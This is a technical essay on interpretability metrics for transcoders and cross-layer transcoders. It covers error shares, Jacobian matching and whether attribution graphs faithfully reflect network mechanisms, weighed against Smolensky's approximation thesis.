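Every path traced back from a logit ends at a node without inputs, which is either a token or an error node. The total influence of the tokens on the logit and that of the error nodes therefore add up to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' share, and the rest can be called the error share.

The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from tokens and features, with each node weighted by its influence on the logit.

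Suppose that a logit takes 0.6 of its input from a feature and 0.4 from an error node. The feature takes half of its input from a token and half from a second error node. The replacement score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. For the completeness score, the logit has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.6, and the feature has a weight of 0.6 and a share of 0.5:

(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.56

The completeness score is higher because it gives credit for the feature's role in the last step, even where the feature's own input comes from an error. The replacement score counts only chains that lead all the way back to the prompt. (This calculation averages over nodes with inputs. Including the token and the two error nodes as fully explained would raise the completeness score to 0.73, so it is worth checking that two studies use the same convention before comparing their scores.)

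Taking absolute values can also reduce the error's measured share of a feature's input. In the example of the feature that reads along (1, −1), the prediction (2.5, 1.5) might come from two transcoder features, one writing (2.5, 0) and the other (0, 1.5). Their edges would be +2.5 and −1.5, and the error's edge would be +1. The error would then supply half of the net input of 2 but only a fifth of the absolute total of 5. This happens because the two features' contributions each count in full even though they partly cancel, while positive and negative contributions within a single error vector cancel before the absolute value is taken. Graphs with more active features may therefore get better scores without being more accurate.

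The scores can also exaggerate the role of errors. If two error nodes contribute +1 and −1 to a feature, they have no combined effect on it, but both count toward the error share.

### Scores for different transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues list scores for one example prompt, using dictionaries with 10 million features for the 18-layer model.

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement | Error share |
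|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The completeness scores are nearly the same, but the replacement scores are far apart, probably mostly because the paths differ in length. If every node took a share c of its input from tokens and features, and every path from a token to the logit had n steps, the replacement score would be cⁿ. On another prompt, about countries and their capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. With these lengths as n and the completeness scores as c, the formula gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table. The agreement may be partly luck, since the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.

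On this account, a CLT node depends on errors about as much as a node in the other graph does. The CLT has a better replacement score mainly because its graph has fewer steps at which an error can enter. The scores can't show whether the original network also takes so few steps.

Ameisen and colleagues averaged the scores over 260 prompts and found the same advantage for CLTs. Adding features also improved the scores considerably, but with diminishing returns.

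These figures are for complete or nearly complete graphs, which are too large to read. Researchers therefore first remove the nodes and edges with the least influence, and the removed nodes then count as error. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes that remained under the default settings, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. A graph small enough to read therefore leaves out more than the error nodes alone account for.

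### Open models in 2026

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and scored each on the same 100 prompts. They kept only prompts for which the model predicted the next token correctly but not too easily. All four CLTs have 32,768 features per layer but differ in how their active features are selected.

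| Choice of active features | Active per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The 10 strongest in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| The strongest across a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| The 360 strongest across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

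Error nodes account for 38% to 42% of the influence on the predicted token, but only about 10% of the direct input to an average node.

The JumpReLU CLT has the largest reconstruction error and the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to the CLT's larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths through features. The effect of absolute values may be part of the reason.

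A fairer comparison is between the two CLTs with exactly 360 active features. Choosing the features across all layers, rather than 10 in each, lowers the unexplained variance by only 0.6 percentage points but raises the replacement score by 0.04. It also results in more features in the middle layers and fewer in the last ones. With 10 features in every layer, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remains unexplained. Errors in those layers may damage a graph more than errors near the end, though Zhuo and colleagues did not test this directly.

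*CLT-Forge* (2026), the paper for an open-source training library, reports better scores on smaller models. For GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the replacement score was about 0.8 and the completeness score about 0.95. On the simple prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', GPT-2's replacement score was 0.77. The error share is thus about half that for Qwen3-8B-Base. The smaller models may be easier to describe, but the prompts may also have been easier, so the results don't establish a trend with model size.

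Scores can also depend on the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from features averaged over whole turns of a conversation. Across 300 conversations with two, four or six turns, both scores rose with length. The paper suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that individual tokens may matter less, but it tests neither explanation.

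### Prompts that the dictionary misses

Some attribution graphs fail completely, which averages don't show. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for an office macro that finds and steals passwords, disguising the request with misspellings and random capitals, and the model refuses. In the attribution graph, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes. Features related to refusal are active at the end of the prompt, but it is impossible to trace what activated them.

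Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised, because the CLT had been trained on more typical text. They think that errors in general arise partly because their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model knows. Zhuo and colleagues' scaling results are consistent with this. Doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. If the trend for the number of features continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features, which would require much more compute but nothing new in principle.

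Marks and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their SAE circuits, where error nodes generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better. They suggested that this share could be used to measure SAE quality.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, made a good dictionary fit worse by changing the model. They edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, which makes small changes to the MLP weights in several layers. After one edit, for example, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then built attribution graphs for the edited model with a CLT trained on the unedited one.

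On prompts about the edited fact, including rephrased ones, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06. On prompts about other subjects, which tested facts the edit should not have affected, neither score changed much. Friedman and Song take this to mean that the error nodes absorbed what the CLT could no longer model, though they note that they infer this from two summary scores. The graph for the Eiffel Tower prompt was still of some use, despite a replacement score of only 0.49. Its newly active features included one for Rome in Italy and others for Roman history and the papacy.

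In both examples, the local replacement model still matches the original model, refusing the disguised request and placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, whether or not the features explain why. In their paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error nodes.

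### What the scores leave out

A low error share doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, which can be the most important step in the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The model answers "B", the letter next to 1945. The graph mostly shows that a feature for what follows "(b)" promotes this answer. It doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct and used this to choose where to attend. This omission lowers neither score, because both measure only influence that travels along edges.

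The scores also don't measure whether people can interpret the features. They depend on numbers such as activations and directions, but explanations use labels, and Ameisen and colleagues regard this mismatch as another major source of error. Their labels are usually much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature is active. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted the word was active on only some of the prompts, and they had no precise description of what distinguished those prompts from the others.

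In practice, researchers group features with similar roles and give each group one label, such as "say DAG" in a graph for an acronym. This simplified graph, rather than the full one, resembles an explanation in terms of concepts. It would still be approximate even if there were no error nodes.

### An exact match by construction

An exact model made partly of readable features might seem to refute Smolensky's approximation thesis. It doesn't, because the exactness has nothing to do with the features. For any prediction ŷ at all,

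y = ŷ + (y − ŷ)

A transcoder with random weights, or one that always outputs zero, would also give a local replacement model that matches the original perfectly. The match is therefore no evidence of whether the network has an exact description in terms of concepts, a rough one or none.

The same correction would work for Smolensky's network that answers questions about an electric circuit. An observer could predict each answer from Ohm's law, record how far the network's answer differs, and add the difference back. The result would match every recorded answer, including those that violate the law. But this would not make Ohm's law an exact description of the network, and the recorded differences would not help predict its next answer.

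The graph's edges are also exact, in that they divide each feature's score correctly among its inputs in the local replacement model. This makes no difference, because some of those inputs are error nodes, which no one has interpreted. The graph also applies to only one prompt, while Smolensky's thesis concerns regularities that hold across many inputs.

Evidence against the thesis would have to come from transcoders without the correction. If their errors were negligible on a wide range of text, their features were readable, and they came with an account of attention, there would be a real case that the network has an exact concept-level description. No current dictionary comes close to meeting these conditions.

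### The error share as evidence

The error share might support Smolensky's thesis, even if an exact match wouldn't count against it. The thesis predicts that a description in terms of concepts will leave something out, and every graph described here depends partly on error nodes.

This is weak support, because we would also expect errors if the dictionaries were just too small or badly trained. One example is the transcoder that failed to recover the exact description of Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer.

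The size of the error share is also hard to use as evidence of how far a network departs from a conceptual description, because it can change while the network stays the same. On one prompt and one network, it was 39% with a CLT and 63% with separate transcoders. On Qwen3-8B-Base, choosing the active features differently changed it by 4 percentage points.

The factual edits are slightly different, because they did change the network. But a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome seems no less suited to a conceptual description than one that places it in Paris. The replacement score fell by about 0.3 because the dictionary no longer fitted the model. (One could object that MEMIT writes facts in an unnatural form that really is harder to describe. Friedman and Song also fine-tuned the CLT on the edited model's activations for general text. The score did not recover, but this is not a strong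 test, since such text rarely involves the edited fact.)

Error nodes haven't been interpreted, but they may still be interpretable. On the disguised request, something in the errors probably led to the features for refusal. It was most likely the information that the user wants malware, which is an ordinary concept. The grammar circuit also suggests that errors can be interpretable, since most of its errors' effect on the output passed through features that later SAEs captured.

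The error share is therefore more useful for comparing dictionaries than for testing Smolensky's thesis. It would be more relevant to the thesis if it stopped falling as dictionaries grew, both on ordinary text and in graphs that also explained attention. The diminishing returns that Ameisen and colleagues found could be the start of such a plateau, or they could be the slow, steady improvement that Zhuo and colleagues measured, in which each doubling of dictionary size removes about a tenth of the remaining unexplained variance. Zhuo and colleagues tested only dictionaries with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, a range too narrow to distinguish between the two.

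## Whether a smaller gap means the same mechanism

Every measure of the gap so far compares a dictionary's results with the network's. But two procedures can reach the same results by different steps, as two sorting algorithms do. If a dictionary and a network differ in this way, the explanation will be wrong about how the network works, even if the features are readable and the errors tiny. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for agreement in the steps. They test for it by making the same change in both systems and comparing the effects.

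A transcoder stands in for a computation, so it can give the right output on every training example and still misrepresent how the network produces it. This problem is much less serious for an ordinary SAE. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that SAE features only describe what an activation contains. If they are readable and add up to the activation, the description is valid, even if it is awkward for studying computation.

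### Why zero error is not enough

Suppose an MLP computes ReLU(x₁), and x₁ equals x₂ in all the training text. A transcoder with one feature that reads x₂ has a squared error of zero on that text. Its output gap is also zero, because the later layers receive the same vector the MLP would have given them. On a new text with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the MLP outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 0.

Neither loss can detect this during training, because both depend only on the transcoder's outputs on the training inputs. Two transcoders that agree on all of those inputs get the same score. The sparsity penalty can distinguish them, but it favors the one with fewer active features, which may not be the one that resembles the network.

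The output objective is a weaker constraint than matching activations, because wrong activations can still lead to the right prediction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's. They hope that varied training text and matching the model at every layer make this less likely.

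### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's toy network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each number is either zero or drawn at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network learns the two neurons per number almost exactly, so the usual method works in this case.

Olah then mixed in one input many times over: p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that adds

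p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the score on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so the feature writes (1, 1, 1, 0, …), which is correct. On most other inputs p·x is below 2 and the feature stays off. The ordinary features for the first three numbers rotated slightly, so that they no longer activate on p.

The network does not treat p specially. It handles the three numbers separately, with three active neurons, while the transcoder uses a single feature that has memorized the answer. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. He notes that such features are fine when the network itself has memorized something, as language models very likely have with some texts.

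Datapoint features require both a repeated input and a penalty on active features. How strongly the transcoder memorizes depends on how often the input repeats multiplied by the size of the penalty. Neither squared error nor an output objective would prevent these features, because the transcoder's output on the repeated input is correct.

The difference appears as soon as the input moves away from p. If the input's first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1) for the first three numbers. The transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), with the constants above and the ordinary features still off.

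### Matching the Jacobian

This suggests training on how the output changes as well as on the output itself. The Jacobian of a layer lists how fast each output changes with each input. At p, and for the first three numbers only, the two Jacobians in the example are

| | Network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

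According to the transcoder, every output depends on all three inputs. Olah's proposed extra loss is the sum of the squared differences between the entries,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

which is 6 here. For a single ReLU layer, he argues, this is a natural way to compare mechanisms. The Jacobian is a sum of one term for each active neuron, built from its input and output weights, and it stays the same if someone reorders the neurons or doubles a neuron's input weights and halves its output weights.

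The full matrices are too expensive to compute for a large model, so he uses an estimate. For a random vector v, the average of

K ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

equals the full loss. If v has length 1 and a uniformly random direction, K is the number of inputs. Taking v = (1, 0, 0) in the example, the network's output changes by (1, 0, 0) and the transcoder's by (1, 1, 1). The squared difference is 2, and multiplying by 3 gives 6. Other choices of v give other values, but they average to 6.

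Adding this term to the training loss removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three numbers in p stayed slightly rotated.

Transcoders also learned features that exploit the new term. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to a penalty on summed activations, but it has a large effect on the Jacobian. For example, a feature with score 50x₁ − 49.99 has an activation of only 0.01 at x₁ = 1, yet changes 50 times as fast as x₁. The tanh penalty used for CLTs reduces the problem because it comes closer to counting active features. Olah also suggests penalizing each feature's contribution to the Jacobian directly.

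Even without gaming, Olah doesn't think a perfect match is desirable. If a real network spreads one property over ten neurons, the property's presence switches on all ten. The Jacobian then has one strong direction for the property and nine weak ones for other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that copied all ten directions would be modeling side effects of superposition. Olah therefore wants a closer match than current training gives, but not an exact one. He presents all of this as preliminary, and he tested the new loss only on toy problems.

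### Jacobians in language models

In real models, transcoders match the Jacobian poorly. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) compared transcoders with an MLP replacement made of many linear maps, only a few of which are active on each token. On Anthropic's 18-layer research model, this replacement's Jacobian was much more similar to the MLP's than that of a transcoder with the same number of active units. Larger transcoders also appeared to match the MLP's Jacobian less well than smaller ones.

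Larger dictionaries usually have smaller errors, so here a smaller gap seems to go with a less faithful mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the linear maps' advantage to a weakness of plain transcoders, which can respond to small changes only along the directions of their active features. Skip transcoders also address this weakness. That limit doesn't explain why faithfulness declines with dictionary size, because it depends only on the number of active features. One possible explanation is that a larger dictionary has room for more narrow features that work like entries in a table. Lindsey and colleagues mention transcoder features for single cases of addition, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, where the network may be using a more general geometric method.

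Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a public transcoder with that of the MLP it replaces, two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, and measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The features that copy single neurons also reached about 0.3 alone, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Most of the dictionary therefore improves the reconstruction but adds almost nothing to the match in local behavior.

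A similarity of 0.3 is weaker evidence of a different mechanism than it seems. If an MLP responded equally strongly along 1,000 directions, the best possible transcoder with 100 active features would have a similarity of √(100/1000), or about 0.32. Real MLPs respond unequally, so the maximum is higher, but it is still below 1. The comparison between the two kinds of feature also favors those that copy neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. A feature that correctly picked out a property spread over many neurons would match the Jacobian only in part, for the reason Olah gives.

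Korznikov and colleagues avoid this difficulty by testing on a sparse transformer whose true features are known. There too, a transcoder with a tiny error had features that often differed from the true ones.

### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

Olah thinks matching a network layer by layer leaves limited room for a different mechanism. If two sorting algorithms must have the same memory contents after every operation, they are probably the same algorithm. A separate transcoder for each layer is similarly constrained, because it has to produce the right output after a single nonlinear step.

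A CLT has more freedom because its features can write to any later layer, so it can compute the contents of a late layer directly from an early one. Its results must match the model's at every layer, but it doesn't have to compute each result from the one before it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper by Lange and colleagues, demonstrates this on a network they built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is +1 or −1. The first MLP has four neurons:

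e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second MLP has one neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition and no doubt about the steps.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the output of both MLPs perfectly, but with enough pressure toward sparsity it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching values. Separate transcoders also reconstructed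 both outputs perfectly, and the one for the second layer read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

The original network can no longer compute the answer if we cut the connection between its two MLPs, but the CLT's account of the network doesn't include that connection.

The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut. For the input a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, e, g and i are all 1. A dictionary that followed the real steps would need three active features, while the CLT needs one. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize that feature for writing to another layer. A penalty based on the length of a feature's concatenated output directions adds only a little for the extra write, because two writes of length 1 count as √2 instead of 2.

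The same reduction makes CLTs attractive when several layers strengthen one property. Those layers all add to one direction, so merging them loses little. In the XOR network, the second layer computes something new from the first layer's results. The training loss doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Objections to the example

One reader asked for inputs on which the CLT gives a different answer from the network, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The reader thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

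The XOR network itself supports the reply. Consider a hand-made shortcut in which four first-layer features copy e, f, g and h, and four more compute

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one feature for each combination of signs. The sum of these last four equals i for every input between −1 and 1, whole number or not. With a = 0.9, b = −0.9, c = 0.8 and d = −0.8, for example, the network has e = 0.8, g = 0.6 and i = 0.4, and the shortcut gives 1.8 + 1.6 − 3 = 0.4. No new input in this range would reveal the difference. But if someone sets e to zero when both XORs are true, the network's answer changes from 1 to 0, while the shortcut predicts that it stays at 1. So the shortcut does make a wrong prediction, about an intervention instead of an input. (This is not the solution the CLT learned, which may well fail on values in between.)

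Another reader asked whether the missing steps matter if a one-layer description can be exact. A CLT that skips the second layer is fine for predicting the answer, but researchers use CLTs to find out how a network works, and this network computes the answer in two steps.

It is less clear how far the example applies to large models. With 16 possible inputs, a lookup table is easy to build. A language model has far too many inputs for a complete table, so a CLT may have to use more of the intermediate steps.

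### Signs of skipping in real models

No one knows the true steps in a real language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They trained a CLT and a set of separate transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active in each. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the separate transcoders jointly on a summed loss. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

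They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, made with a public CLT and public separate transcoders. With the CLT, nearly all the contribution to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers, whereas the contribution built up steadily through the network with separate transcoders.

In a newer CLT, Zhuo and colleagues let training decide how to distribute 360 active features over the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an average of 10 per layer. The third layer received 13.8, more than its small error would justify, and the last layer received 0.9. This fits the idea that early features help reconstruct later layers. But the largest number, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the part of the network that is hardest to reconstruct. The extreme concentration in GPT-2's first layer is therefore not a general property of CLTs. An uneven distribution is also only weak evidence of skipping,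 because merging repeated work across layers would produce it too.

Lange and colleagues' most concrete case is the MIT software license, which Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The graph from separate transcoders includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and features that promote forms of "sell". The CLT's graph has no counterpart to the verb features and looks like pure memorization, with direct links from the first layers to the answer.

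The verb features seem to be real. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect on a made-up license, which the model could not have memorized.

A commenter found this unconvincing as a separate argument, since the CLT could just have missed one middle-layer feature. Lange answered that the penalty encourages the CLT to miss such features, but one case isn't enough to establish how often that happens. The researchers also concede that the CLT could be right about the license and that separate transcoders could have added structure the model doesn't use there. The suppression experiment makes that less likely, though it doesn't show how much the verb features normally contribute.

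Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a similar case. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produce a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen one another over several layers. The CLT collapses the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, and this mutual strengthening disappears from the graph. If the network does strengthen the features this way, the CLT is unfaithful to its mechanism.

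Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the features of two public CLTs, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence against the cross-layer connections. But a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers would also resemble no single neuron, so the result doesn't distinguish such a feature from a shortcut.

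Lange and colleagues' preferred remedy is to penalize each layer a feature writes to separately, so that writing to two layers adds 2 to the penalty instead of √2. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were distributed. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the tanh penalty roughly counts active features and depends only slightly on how much each one writes. Limiting each feature to writing to the next few layers would be a more direct remedy, but Lange and colleagues had not tested it.

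### Perturbing the original model

An explanation taken from a replacement model primarily explains the replacement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this to biology, where findings from a laboratory organism hold for another species only if the two are alike in the relevant way. The usual check is to change a feature and observe how the original model responds. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers replaced a feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This tests the CLT's features on the original model, so a CLT with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that don't occur.

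Ameisen and colleagues tested attribution graphs systematically on 20 prompts by removing each feature in a graph from the original model and measuring how much later features changed. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the model's output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

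This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the network, but the test's design favors a positive result. If attention is frozen, removing a feature's direction from the residual stream almost has to lower the score of any later feature that reads along it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test concerns knock-on effects, where one feature changes a second, which then changes a third. Influence also ignores signs, so the correlation tests only the size of an effect, not whether it strengthens or weakens the later feature.

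A harder test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, with attention frozen, and compared how the activations shifted at each later layer. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length, so most of the error at that layer could come from direction alone.

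The largest CLT for this model had a reconstruction error of 11.5%, so it predicts the network's normal activations much better than the response to a change. The mismatch grew with every further layer. Larger dictionaries had better reconstructions, but they did slightly worse on the direction of the shift and considerably worse on its size.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in size comes from the frozen normalization factors rather than the features, because the original network can rescale its activations after a change and the local replacement model can't. Separate transcoders had about the same cosine similarities as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer later, but in the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster. So if CLTs do skip steps in this model, that didn't make them clearly worse at this test.

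*DifFRACT* repeats the feature-removal test on FLUX.1[schnell], the image model described earlier, with separate transcoders. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 most influential features, removed each one from the original model and measured the effect on the other 29. The targets came from the paper's case studies, so they are not a random sample.

| | Graphs for image features | Graphs for text features |
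|---|---|---|
| Target's input that comes from features | 46% | 84% |
| Target's input that comes from error nodes | 30% | 3.5% |
| Rank correlation with measured effects | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Linear correlation with measured effects | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The first correlation is close to the 0.72 for Anthropic's language model, although the two tests differ in their details. Comparing the columns is more informative here. Graphs for text features depend far less on errors but rank the effects of removing a feature less accurately. Much of this difference in accuracy comes from pairs with weak or moderate influence, whose measured effects vary widely. The linear correlation, which depends mostly on the strongest pairs, is nearly the same in both columns. Still, the graphs with the smaller gap did not predict the effects better.

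Successful interventions can also be poor evidence for the particular path in a graph. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for white. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature together with three others on eight such prompts. When they took the three from the attribution graph, the model produced the requested color in 82.1% of images. When they chose features that are often active at the same time as the "red" one, it did so in 76.7%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images instead of 21.7%. So the graph was useful, but most of the success didn't depend on the causal links in it.

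Many of Anthropic's checks were coarse as well. The researchers typically changed groups of features, tried several layers and kept the layer with the largest effect. They often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation, because setting it to zero did too little. These tests can confirm that a mechanism has roughly the predicted effect, but an exact description of the mechanism should also predict the size of that effect.

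### What the objective can secure

Matching every layer limits how far the mechanism can diverge from the original model's, especially with a separate transcoder for each layer. Matching only the output loosens this limit, so end-to-end SAEs face the objection that they may reach the right prediction through a different mechanism. But matching every layer doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because datapoint features and skipped steps can both occur with zero squared error.

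A loss that also compares how outputs respond to changes in inputs comes closer to testing whether the mechanism is the same, provided it compares these responses one layer at a time. In the hand-made shortcut for the XOR network, the final answer responds to a, b, c and d exactly as it does in the original, so the Jacobian of the whole network would not show the difference. The Jacobian of the second MLP would, because i depends on e, f, g and h in the original network but on none of them in the shortcut.

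This is a reason to doubt that a better objective would restore an exact symbolic description. Training on KL divergence can shrink the output gap, but even a gap of zero would show only that the description predicts the network's behavior on familiar text. Ohm's law meets a similar standard for Smolensky's network for electric circuits, yet he denied that the law describes how the network works.

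But unfaithful dictionaries are not evidence for his thesis. The XOR network was built from an exact symbolic description, and the CLT missed it because of the CLT's penalty. The same is true of the absolute-value network and its datapoint feature. Both failures come from the training, and a different loss or kind of dictionary corrects them.

Olah's point about superposition is more favorable to Smolensky. If a network's neurons each serve many properties, its exact response to a small change includes weak effects from properties not present in the text. Reproducing these effects would make a transcoder more exact but harder to read, whatever objective it was trained on. How much this matters depends on how large the effects are in real models. Olah's account of them is an informal expectation, and he has not measured them.
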